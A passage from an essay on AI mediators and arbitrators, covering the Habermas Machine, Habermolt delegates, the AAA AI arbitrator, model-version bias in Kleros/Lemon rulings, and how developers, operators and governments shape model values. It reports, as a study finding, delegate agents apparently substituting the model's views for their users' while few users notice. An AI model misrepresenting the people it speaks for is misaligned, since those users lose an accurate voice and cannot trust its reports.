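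### Delegates that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write, rank and criticise. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It regularly checks the open deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement. The user can correct any of this later.

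The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while opinions that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own views were replacing the user's. If so, a vote among a hundred delegates could largely reflect one model's views. Few users would catch it, because only 8 of the 91 who submitted opinions through the platform's own agents ever revised one.

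Delegates have done better at a simpler task. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending. When artificial delegates that had learned absent voters' habits voted for them, the results matched those under full turnout. But predicting someone's vote on a list of projects is probably easier than predicting the case they would make on a new question.

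Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two other language models as judges. Telling a model to be specific raised its average score for practical detail from 1.8 to 3.9 on a five-point scale under one judge, and from 1.4 to 2.9 under the other. The two judges gave conflicting results on whether the specific statements still represented the participants. The specific statements beat the ordinary version in 26 per cent of clear comparisons under one judge and 87 per cent under the other. How much representation a group gives up for detail is therefore uncertain, but whoever writes the prompt clearly has a large effect on how much detail the group gets.

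Vague wording also shifts power to whoever later settles the details. If both parties endorse "adequate support for rural schools", an official will decide how much money that means. AI may encourage such wording even when nobody has asked it to mediate. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that groups with AI agents as ordinary members converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative expressions.

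### What the designer chooses

Participants can notice when the process stops more easily than any other design choice. Anyone could see that the 2024 procedure ended after one round of critiques. But that round raised the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36, so if a designer had stopped at the first draft, the minority would have had less weight and no way to measure the difference. On Habermolt, the winning statement can change whenever an agent adds a draft or a user makes an edit, so the result depends on when someone reads it.

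It is also fairly easy to see who counts as a participant. The Habermas Machine gives each person's predicted ranking equal weight. In a legislature, the designer would have to decide whether the participants are members or parties. If each party submits one opinion, a party with 40 seats counts as much as one with 94, and the larger party would object. People outside the chamber, such as parents affected by a school budget, might not count at all. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, want the system to recognise that some people have more to lose. But participants cannot see how well the model predicts each person's preferences. Someone whose preferences it often gets wrong effectively has a weaker vote in the simulated election.

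The designer also decides what the system maximises. Here it is predicted endorsement, but it could have been factual accuracy or the chance that an agreement lasts. Participants can learn the voting rule if the designer publishes it, but they cannot tell from the winning text alone whether the Schulze method or the Borda count chose it. Even if the rule is published, they may not understand it. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an objection by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they misunderstood choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model.

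The hardest choice to notice is which statements the system can generate, and this begins with the question. For the 2024 study, the researchers used a language model to generate 10,000 questions from 175 examples they had written, then removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández observes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the examples asked about horoscopes but not about the regulation of large technology companies. He accepts that the system could work equally well on questions that participants choose themselves, and a legislature would surely insist on choosing its own.

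The drafting model can also change what people meant. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. All the models shifted the posts in consistent directions, for example towards feminism. A model's stated opinion did not always predict the direction of its edits. On atheism, the models expressed favourable views but tended to edit posts against it. A party could spot such a change in its own submission by comparing the two texts, but this would be much harder in a statement that blends five people's opinions.

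Habermolt offers a partial remedy because an agent can submit its own draft if an important position seems to be missing. That does not help if all the agents run on similar models and overlook the same option.

### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández mainly criticizes the Habermas Machine for treating agreement as necessary. The procedure cannot end with a finding that the positions are irreconcilable, because a ranking always has a winner, even if everyone dislikes every draft. He thinks DeepMind's researchers misread Habermas, who wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement but did not make agreement its purpose. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

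On this view, the system is built on one idea of democracy, in which people hold private preferences and a good procedure finds the text that best satisfies those preferences. Other theories treat conflict as a permanent part of politics, or hold that citizens owe one another reasons in public. Participants in the Habermas Machine write and rate statements alone, and never have to answer an opponent. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, adds in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the 2024 study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He also worries that people will examine a draft less critically if they believe its author is neutral.

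Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, replying that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without sharing every view in it. Disagreement may persist afterwards. They also argued that people need some agreement to act together, and that the system should be one part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants.

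The reply is convincing for a citizens' assembly, whose report can record that members agreed on one point and split on another. It is less useful for a deadlocked legislature, because a budget has to contain a figure. But the criticism is also weaker there, because the deadline, rather than the designer, makes agreement necessary. The designer could also let the process end by reporting that no agreement was reached. The 2024 study collected endorsement ratings as well as rankings, and a rule could require a minimum rating before any statement counts as agreed.

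Another answer is to let people argue between drafts. In an experiment in *Beyond Moderation*, an AI wrote consensus statements between rounds of discussion. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those with the most extreme initial views. But the AI also proposed what they should discuss next, which gave it some control of the agenda. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions and use them to help people understand and express views. They accept using models to summarise thousands of comments, provided the summaries preserve minority perspectives. It is harder to say whether drafting a compromise fits within these limits, because the drafter has to judge what each side should give up.

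### What the right to reject leaves to the drafter

In the earlier budget example, both sides would accept any draft between $470 million and $530 million if the only alternative were a shutdown. Their right to reject a draft stops the drafter from proposing $540 million, but not from proposing $525 million instead of $500 million.

Parties can usually make a counter-offer, which limits the drafter to terms that both prefer to further talks. If they expect another month of talks to cost each of them $8 million and end in a $500 million settlement, both will accept any draft between $492 million and $508 million, which narrows the drafter's range from $60 million to $16 million. The range widens as delay becomes more expensive, so a drafter has the most power just before a deadline, when the parties also have the least time to examine its text.

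Party leaders have staff and lawyers and know what they want, so they would read a draft far more carefully than Habermolt's users read their agents' opinions. Careful reading can reveal a bad clause, but not the better compromises that the system discarded or never wrote. A party recovers some of the drafter's power if it can add its own text to the drafts being ranked.

A budget with hundreds of items gives the drafter further discretion. Two packages may be equally good for both parties and differ only in how they affect people outside the negotiation. For instance, one might delay repairs to rural roads, while the other delays the purchase of software from the AI's developer. Neither party has a reason to reject either package, so the drafter alone decides between them. There is no public evidence that DeepMind has used the Habermas Machine to steer a choice like this. But the parties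 would have little reason to look for such bias, because it would harm neither of them.

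## How an AI arbitrator decides a case

An arbitrator's award binds both sides, whereas either party can refuse a mediator's draft. The best-documented AI arbitrator belongs to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that has administered more than eight million disputes since 1926. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AI arbitrator became available in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses. It now takes commercial disputes as well.

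### From filing to award

Suppose a roofing contractor says a building owner owes it $40,000 for extra work, and the owner says it never approved the work in writing. Their contract sends disputes to the American Arbitration Association (AAA). Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the contractor files a short description of the dispute and a copy of the arbitration clause, pays $2,500 and agrees to use the AI system. The owner has ten business days to agree as well. If the owner refuses, the AAA refunds the fee and moves the case to its ordinary procedure.

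If the owner agrees, the contractor has ten business days to submit its argument, evidence such as invoices and emails, and any legal authorities. The owner then has ten business days to answer, and the contractor has another ten to reply. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and authorities, and the parties can correct mistakes. It also writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, which the parties can also comment on. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) sees this check as an answer to the common complaint that the judge or arbitrator did not properly understand the evidence or the arguments.

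The AI also chooses the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. That person must disclose any interest or relationship that could raise doubts about their impartiality. If a party objects, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the next stage, which the parties do not see. The AI summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue. In the roofing case it might consider whether an email from the site manager counts as written approval. After the human comments on the analysis, the AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human can approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, so most of this review probably has to fit into a week. Afterwards the arbitrator can correct a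 typing or arithmetic error but cannot reconsider the decision. Either party can ask a court to enter judgment on the award.

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and refined it with help from experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). The underlying models come from OpenAI, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, which excerpts an article in The Verge. OpenAI is thus the developer of the base model, and the AAA is an operator that does an unusually large share of the work of adapting it. Either could change how the system decides cases. Under the AAA's rules, a case follows the version of the rules in force when the claimant filed it, but no rule fixes the version of the model. The rules also require the human arbitrator to disclose conflicts of interest, but they don't require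 anyone to disclose the model's known tendencies.

### Who makes the decision

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and resolves cases 20 to 25 per cent faster. The AAA produced these figures itself, before the system had issued any award. In October 2025, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same range for time, and savings of "35% or greater", based on early testing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had still not issued its first award in March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. There appears to be no later public count of awards.

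The AAA has also estimated that the system can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. That is a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the advertised one. If both parties use all the time the rules allow, the deadlines add up to at least nine weeks, so the 30–45 day figure presumably depends on their filing early.

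There are no published figures on how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft. This matters because the American Arbitration Association describes the division of labour in two ways. It says on its website that a human always decides the outcome, but under its rules the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews and finalises. The *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) had the human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision, and the 2026 version added "revising as needed". Both versions let the arbitrator rewrite the whole draft.

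Even if the AAA published the figure, it would be hard to interpret. If arbitrators approved 95 out of 100 drafts, the drafts might be very good, or the arbitrators might be deferring to them. The AAA could find out by having arbitrators decide some cases from the original documents before seeing any AI analysis. If they reached the AI's result in only 80 out of 100 cases on their own, but approved it in 95 after reading the draft, then the draft would have changed the outcome in about 15 cases, which no one could tell from the human signature on every award.

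The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of analysis to predict an outcome from one party's submission. Quinn Emanuel say the AAA hopes the simulator will make parties less sceptical. If it allows repeated runs, parties can also use it to rehearse their cases.

### Ninety-nine disputes and three models

The AAA keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a different model would have drafted different awards. Some evidence comes from customer disputes at Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Its customers complain about matters such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers, and it sends some of these complaints to Kleros, a platform where randomly selected members of an online community act as jurors. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three of Kleros's leaders, Federico Ast, William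 George and Robert Dean, describe giving 99 of the cases to language models. All the models received the same instructions and followed the same procedure, using the human jurors' decision rules.

| Model | Consumer wins | Company wins | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 | 95% |

Consumers were more than four times as likely to win with Claude Opus 4.7 as with ChatGPT 5.5. Ast and his colleagues say Opus 4.7 came closer to the human jurors, though they do not give the jurors' figure. They then ran the same cases through the next version, Opus 4.8, which reached the same decision as Opus 4.7 in 88 of them. Of the other 11 decisions, 10 changed from favoring the consumer to favoring the company, and one changed the other way.

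A sign test shows whether chance could easily explain such a one-sided result. If the two versions had the same tendencies and differed only through random variation, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. Eleven tosses have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences. Eleven of these have exactly ten heads and one has eleven, so the probability of at least ten heads is 12/2,048, or about 0.006. A result equally lopsided in the consumers' favour would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided probability is twice that:

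*p* = 24/2,048 ≈ 0.012.

A split at least this uneven would therefore occur by chance about once in 85 attempts. The calculation treats the 11 disputes as independent. If several arose from the same security breach, for example, the evidence would be weaker.

Applying the same test to ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 requires knowing how many cases the consumer won under both models, which the article does not report. That number must be between zero and three. If it is three, the models disagreed 11 times, always in the same direction, and *p* ≈ 0.001. If it is zero, they disagreed 17 times, split 14 to 3, and *p* ≈ 0.013. Chance is an unlikely explanation either way.

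All 99 disputes came from one company, and the models all worked from the same instructions. A different prompt might have narrowed the gap between them or reversed it. The authors also have a commercial interest in the result. Kleros sells dispute resolution to companies and advertises Lemon as a client. It already provides panels, and evidence against relying on a single AI model supports the case for them. But the data are public, so others can check the counts.

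A much larger experiment from Vanderbilt Law School found an even wider gap on a different legal question. Five AI systems were asked whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came along and the other side could be fully compensated. Their 158,388 answers varied greatly by model. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. The models were giving advice rather than deciding cases, but they had evidently settled on different answers to a question on which legal scholars also disagree.

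### A stricter burden of proof

The reason Opus 4.8 gave was a stricter view of what a claimant must prove, and it expressed no sympathy for companies. In one of the Lemon cases, a user disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no evidence that the user had authorised the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the user. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the user still had to prove the claim and had not done so. It judged a data breach at a third party more likely than a failure by Lemon. According to Ast and his colleagues, the same reasoning explains the one case that moved in the consumer's favour.

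Many lawyers would prefer the newer version's rulings. But requiring claimants to prove their case, though it sounds neutral, favours companies in these disputes, because consumers make the claims and companies hold most of the records. Opus 4.8 also tended to read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, whereas courts in many countries resolve ambiguity in standard contracts against the company that wrote them. A consumer who read only their own ruling could not know that the previous version would have decided differently.

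The instructions evidently allowed the model to rely on its default standard of proof. An operator could have reduced that reliance by specifying the standard. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Anthropic, which develops Claude, wanted companies to win more often. The change may have been a side effect of training the model to reason more rigorously. But the company's win rate rose by nine percentage points after an update that neither Lemon nor its customers had any say in. An update can therefore make a model favor one side, or favor it more strongly, even if the developer never considers the disputes it affects.

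### What the law allows

American law gives private parties wide freedom to choose who decides their disputes. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements enforceable and requires courts to follow the method of appointment that the parties chose. Courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. The Act does not explicitly require an arbitrator to be human.

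Horton (2024), in the Cornell Law Review, argues that AI is more likely to take over decisions in arbitration than in the courts, and that most objections to AI judges do not apply to AI arbitrators. For example, some AI systems cannot explain their conclusions. This would be a serious defect in a court, but private arbitrators often give no written reasons. Horton is particularly concerned with forced arbitration, in which a company puts an arbitration clause in a standard contract that its customers must accept. Companies and arbitration providers have used the Supreme Court's broad reading of the Federal Arbitration Act to design their own procedures, and he expects some may remove the human decision-maker next.

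The Lemon experiment suggests how a company might use that freedom. Before writing the clause, it could run old disputes through several models and name the one that ruled in its favor most often. Ast and his colleagues point out this incentive and add that a named model may behave differently after an update. The AAA's system avoids the problem for now because, when a dispute arises, either party can refuse the AI and have an ordinary arbitration instead. That protection would disappear if a provider let companies make the AI compulsory in their contracts.

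The law is less clear about human arbitrators who use AI without the parties' agreement. According to Bloomberg Government, *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first court case to raise the questions of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has delegated the job to it, and whether that affects the award.

California has gone furthest in restricting the practice. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 574 by 75–0 in the Assembly and 40–0 in the Senate, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

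Reed Smith (2026) thought that an earlier version of the bill would keep the AAA's AI arbitrator out of California-based cases, and a column in the Daily Journal predicted that the system would become "virtually unusable". Under that version, arbitrators also had to avoid giving AI any task that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions", Law360 reported. Legislators dropped that sentence but kept the central prohibition.

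Whether the final law covers the AAA's system is therefore open to argument. The AAA can say that the AI only prepares a draft and that the human makes the decision. This is harder to maintain because the AAA calls the draft a preliminary decision in its own rules, and that sounds like part of a decision-making process. The AAA might also argue that the arbitrator delegates nothing, because the parties accepted the AI's role before the arbitrator joined the case. But by that argument, the law would not cover an arbitration with no human arbitrator either, which can hardly be what legislators intended.

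The law may also conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state rules that single out arbitration for unfavourable treatment. A Senate analysis of the original bill found few problems with its rules for attorneys but questioned its attempt to control how arbitrators use AI, according to the Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026). The law's section on arbitrators contains no penalty, so it will probably first be tested when a losing party asks a court to throw out an award.

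### Why a legislature is different

The roofing contractor and the owner signed a contract that gives an arbitrator authority over a debt between them. Legislators have no such contract, and if two party leaders signed one, they would be promising the votes of individual members and committing millions of people who had not agreed to it. No court would enter judgment for a budget that the legislature had not passed. A statute could give an AI's awards legal force, but it would have to comply with constitutional limits on delegating the power to make law, and a later majority could repeal it.

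Refusing an AI arbitrator is also much easier in commercial arbitration, where the owner can get a human arbitrator instead at little cost. A political party that refuses one the night before funding expires may face a government shutdown.

The legislature would also lack settled law for the AI to apply. In the roofing case, the system can compare an email with a clause that requires written approval, and the human arbitrator can check its reading. A dispute of interests, such as one over school spending, has no such clause. In October 2025, the AAA itself answered "Not yet" to the question of whether its system suited complex or subjective cases. Human arbitrators set pay for police officers without a contract clause to interpret, but they can look at what similar towns pay. A state budget has fewer close comparisons, and the parties would disagree about which states to use.

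The change in Claude's rulings would be particularly awkward in politics, where there is no natural claimant to bear the burden of proof. In Crupi's proposed Senate panel, the arbitrators would have to judge whether a budget does substantial harm to the minority. A model that requires more evidence will let more budgets through if the minority must prove the harm, and block more if the majority must prove there is none. Senators could agree in advance on who bears the burden, but they would still depend on the model's standard for how much evidence is enough.

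An AI arbitrator for a tied legislature would also have almost no decided cases to follow. The AAA had more than 1,500 construction awards to train its system on, but the Minnesota House has been tied only twice in its history. The arbitrator would therefore have to rely more on its general training, over which the developer has the most control.

A shortage of cases also makes a change in the model harder to detect. A sign test cannot reach the usual 5 per cent threshold with fewer than six changed decisions, even if they all favour the same side. At the rate of change in the Lemon experiment, six changes would take about 54 disputes. A legislature that referred five disputes a year would need almost eleven years to refer that many. It could test a new version on invented disputes instead, but the results might not apply to real ones.

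Political parties are better placed than Lemon's customers to learn how an AI arbitrator decides. A customer will probably have only one dispute with the exchange, while the company takes part in all of them and can learn from each. Both parties in a legislature return for later disputes and have staff who could study the model's past rulings, provided that the operator gives them equal access to the model.

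## Whose values enter through training, instructions and questions

Claude's rulings in the Lemon disputes became more favourable to the company after an update, although nobody had changed the cases or the instructions. Updates are one of five ways somebody's values can enter an AI mediator or arbitrator, and different people control each one.

| Route | Who controls it | What the parties can usually see |
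|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, who selects from what other people have written | Very little |
| Ratings and written rules | The developer and its raters | The published rules, but not the ratings |
| System prompt | The operator, and sometimes the developer | Whatever the author chooses to publish |
| Updates | The developer | A new version number |
| Wording of the question | Whoever submits it | The question, if that person shows it |

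### Training text

A model picks up opinions as well as grammar from its training text. Choosing which languages and websites to include gives the developer only rough control over those opinions, because there is far too much text for anyone to read.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, looked for a link between a model's politics and its maker. They tested 19 models on 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They first asked a model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of that person, from very negative to very positive. This method is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire, and models tend to answer questionnaires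 inconsistently. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the study later appeared in npj Artificial Intelligence.

The models' ratings varied clearly with the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, they gave relatively high ratings to figures associated with equality, minority groups and the environment, while in Russian they favoured critics of the West. Ratings also varied with the developer's home region. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

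The results for American models fit the paper's title less well. Google's Gemini was especially favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok was at the opposite end, as many people would have expected. But the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini.

Even a perfect correlation between a model's politics and its developer's country would not show that anyone intended it. A Chinese company probably trains on more Chinese text, much of it written under censorship. It may hire raters who hold views common in China, and it has to obey Chinese content rules. Its managers may also want a patriotic model. Any of these would lead the model to rate Chinese leaders favourably, but only the last is the company's own political choice. Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their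 models. They argue that the regional differences reflect design choices as well as language, but they count the selection of training text as a design choice, and that selection can have effects nobody planned. Some of the differences may also have arisen in the grading, since each model graded its own descriptions.

### Ratings and written rules

In American politics, post-training seems to affect a model's leaning more than the text it first learned from. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put questions from a large survey of US voters to three families of models, testing both the base model, which has only learned from text, and the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. The base models were mostly near the political centre. All three tuned versions were well to the left of their base models and close to the average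 voter who identifies as a strong Democrat. On the 2022 survey's scale, strong Democrats averaged −3.1 and the tuned models about −2.75. Qwen moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9, and Llama, whose base model already leaned left, 1.0.

These three model families come from Alibaba in China, a research institute in Abu Dhabi and Meta in the United States. It is unlikely that all three developers set out to build models that favor the Democrats in American politics. Their raters may have had similar preferences, or the developers may have used similar examples of good answers. Three families is a small sample, but it is fairly good evidence that a model can develop a strong political lean without its developer planning it.

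Ratings can produce a strong lean from a weak preference. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give either of two answers about school meals, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first. Under the formula that the Habermas Machine uses to predict preferences, that majority corresponds to a lead of about 0.41 points. In a standard form of post-training, the odds of the first answer over the second become

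e^(0.41/β),

where β is a number the developer chooses. A high β keeps the model close to its original behaviour and a low one makes it pursue the ratings harder. If β is 1, the tuned model gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time, just as the raters would. If β is 0.1, it does so about 98 per cent of the time. The developer may choose a low β to make the model more useful, and have no opinion about school meals.

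Aldahoul and colleagues had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, decide 1,749 cases as Supreme Court justices and answer 46 survey questions as voters. As voters, all the models tested were on the Democratic side. As members of Congress, they covered nearly the whole range between the two parties. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering the survey. Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. A legislature therefore could not assume that a model's lean in a voter survey would also apply to budgets.

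Written rules give a developer more deliberate control than ratings do. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. It uses them at several stages of training and has Claude use them to produce artificial training data. A few employees can therefore affect a very large number of answers by writing one sentence.

### Which questions count as contested

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tells its models to support a party. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed by default, to use neutral terms and generally not to volunteer political opinions. OpenAI also makes objectivity a default. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override that default, whereas context alone can change style, such as tone.

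Both companies let operators change the default. Anthropic's example is a debate-practice service that wants one-sided arguments. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with fixed rules first, then OpenAI's own system messages, the operator's instructions (it calls the operator a "developer") and the user's. An operator could therefore tell either company's model to favour one party's budget priorities, unless a higher rule forbade it, and the parties might never see the instruction.

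OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover models that customers build into their own services, which is how a legislature would probably use one. OpenAI may also insert system messages in those services without the customer knowing what they contain, or even that they exist. Anthropic keeps some detailed guidelines unpublished, though it says they should never conflict with its constitution.

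Both companies have to decide which questions need balance. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. But the constitution does not specify whose consensus counts, or how much disagreement means there is no consensus.

Suppose one party says that a tax cut will pay for itself through economic growth, and the other says it will cost $100 million. If the model treats the second party's estimate as settled, the budget has a $100 million gap. If it treats the matter as contested and uses the midpoint, the gap is $50 million. Either answer could come from a model designed to be neutral. The model cannot treat every disputed claim as open, because a party could then improve its position by denying facts. Unless the operator specifies which claims to treat as settled,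 the developer's training determines this.

Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics "is not fully neutral" and hopes that people with a wide range of views can accept its value judgments. OpenAI consulted the public on its rules and found broad agreement on objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about where to set limits on speech, including political content, and OpenAI did not adopt every suggested change. Even a test of neutrality involves value judgments, because someone has to choose the topics and prompts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, for example, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics.

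Developers can also change the rules. Anthropic's 2023 constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the University of Oxford (2026) points out that the 2026 version does not use the term "human rights", though it covers some of the same subjects, such as privacy and equal treatment. The change might not matter in most disputes, but a party whose case rests on religious freedom would want to know about it. OpenAI says that staff from many departments approve changes to its rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic does not say who must approve changes to its own. Published rules also do not guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI's rules can be up to about three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and the company admits that training can accidentally teach a model to break them.

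### How xAI changed Grok

A system prompt can have more effect than a model's default behavior. Aldahoul and colleagues had American voters discuss policy with language models. The models had no detectable persuasive effect unless they were told to argue one side. With that instruction, voters' attitudes shifted by more than ten percentage points compared with conversations without it.

The best-documented case of a developer changing a deployed model's political answers is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from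 changing them without review. If xAI's account is right, one person was able to change the political answers of a chatbot with millions of users.

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and said he was working on it. On 4 July he said that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Within days, the published prompt included instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate.

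On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness from Grok's published prompt, which many people had blamed. Four days later xAI apologized and instead attributed the messages to a change in code outside the model, which was live for 16 hours and led Grok to imitate extremist posts. Outsiders therefore could not have worked out what went wrong from the published prompt alone.

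The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on political questions for its September 2025 article *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left. One change followed Musk's wishes closely. On 10 July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates instead.

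This is much stronger evidence of intent than a correlation with the developer's country, because Musk publicly objected to particular answers and those answers then changed. The control was also imprecise. xAI surely did not want its chatbot to praise Hitler, and a simple push to the right would not have moved a third of the answers to the left. An arbitrator's developer could make a similar change far less visibly, because the parties to a budget dispute would see only one ruling from one version, whereas Grok's answers were public and Musk announced what he disliked.

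### Governments that act through developers

A government can change a model's values indirectly, through its power over developers. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that loses a contract for breaking these terms may also have to pay for removing its model.

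The order lets vendors meet part of this requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts, which would help the parties to a dispute. But its definition of neutrality singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, so the order takes a side on a contested question while demanding neutrality. Buyl and colleagues had warned in general terms that rules requiring neutrality are open to political abuse because nobody can define it. They would rather governments require transparency about design choices and prevent a few models from dominating.

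The order covers only what federal agencies buy, but a developer that sells one model to everyone has a reason to make it comply for all customers. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic described its efforts to train Claude for political even-handedness in November 2025, as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that these efforts combined system prompts with training that rewards what the company considers neutral answers, some of which may mention respect for traditional values and institutions. The Decoder saw this as an attempt to satisfy political demands in the US. The timing fits that explanation, but a company that wants customers in both parties would have had reason to do the same under any president.

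China regulates what models may say to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the subversion of state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of those on a second list. The second list must include questions about China's political system, so a developer cannot comply by making its model refuse all political questions. A Chinese developer's model may therefore lean towards the state's positions because the developer is following the law, whatever its staff believe.

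The American government has also treated a developer's control over its models as a security risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

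The litigation continues. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, but the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument relies only on Anthropic's ability to give Claude a lean, not on Claude having one or Anthropic having created it. A minority party could make the same argument about any developer whose model decides budget disputes. But the remedy the Pentagon wanted, using Claude without the developer's restrictions, would not reassure the minority. If the governing party can pressure the developer through contracts and designations, it has influence over the arbitrator that the minority lacks.

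### "I asked Gemini"

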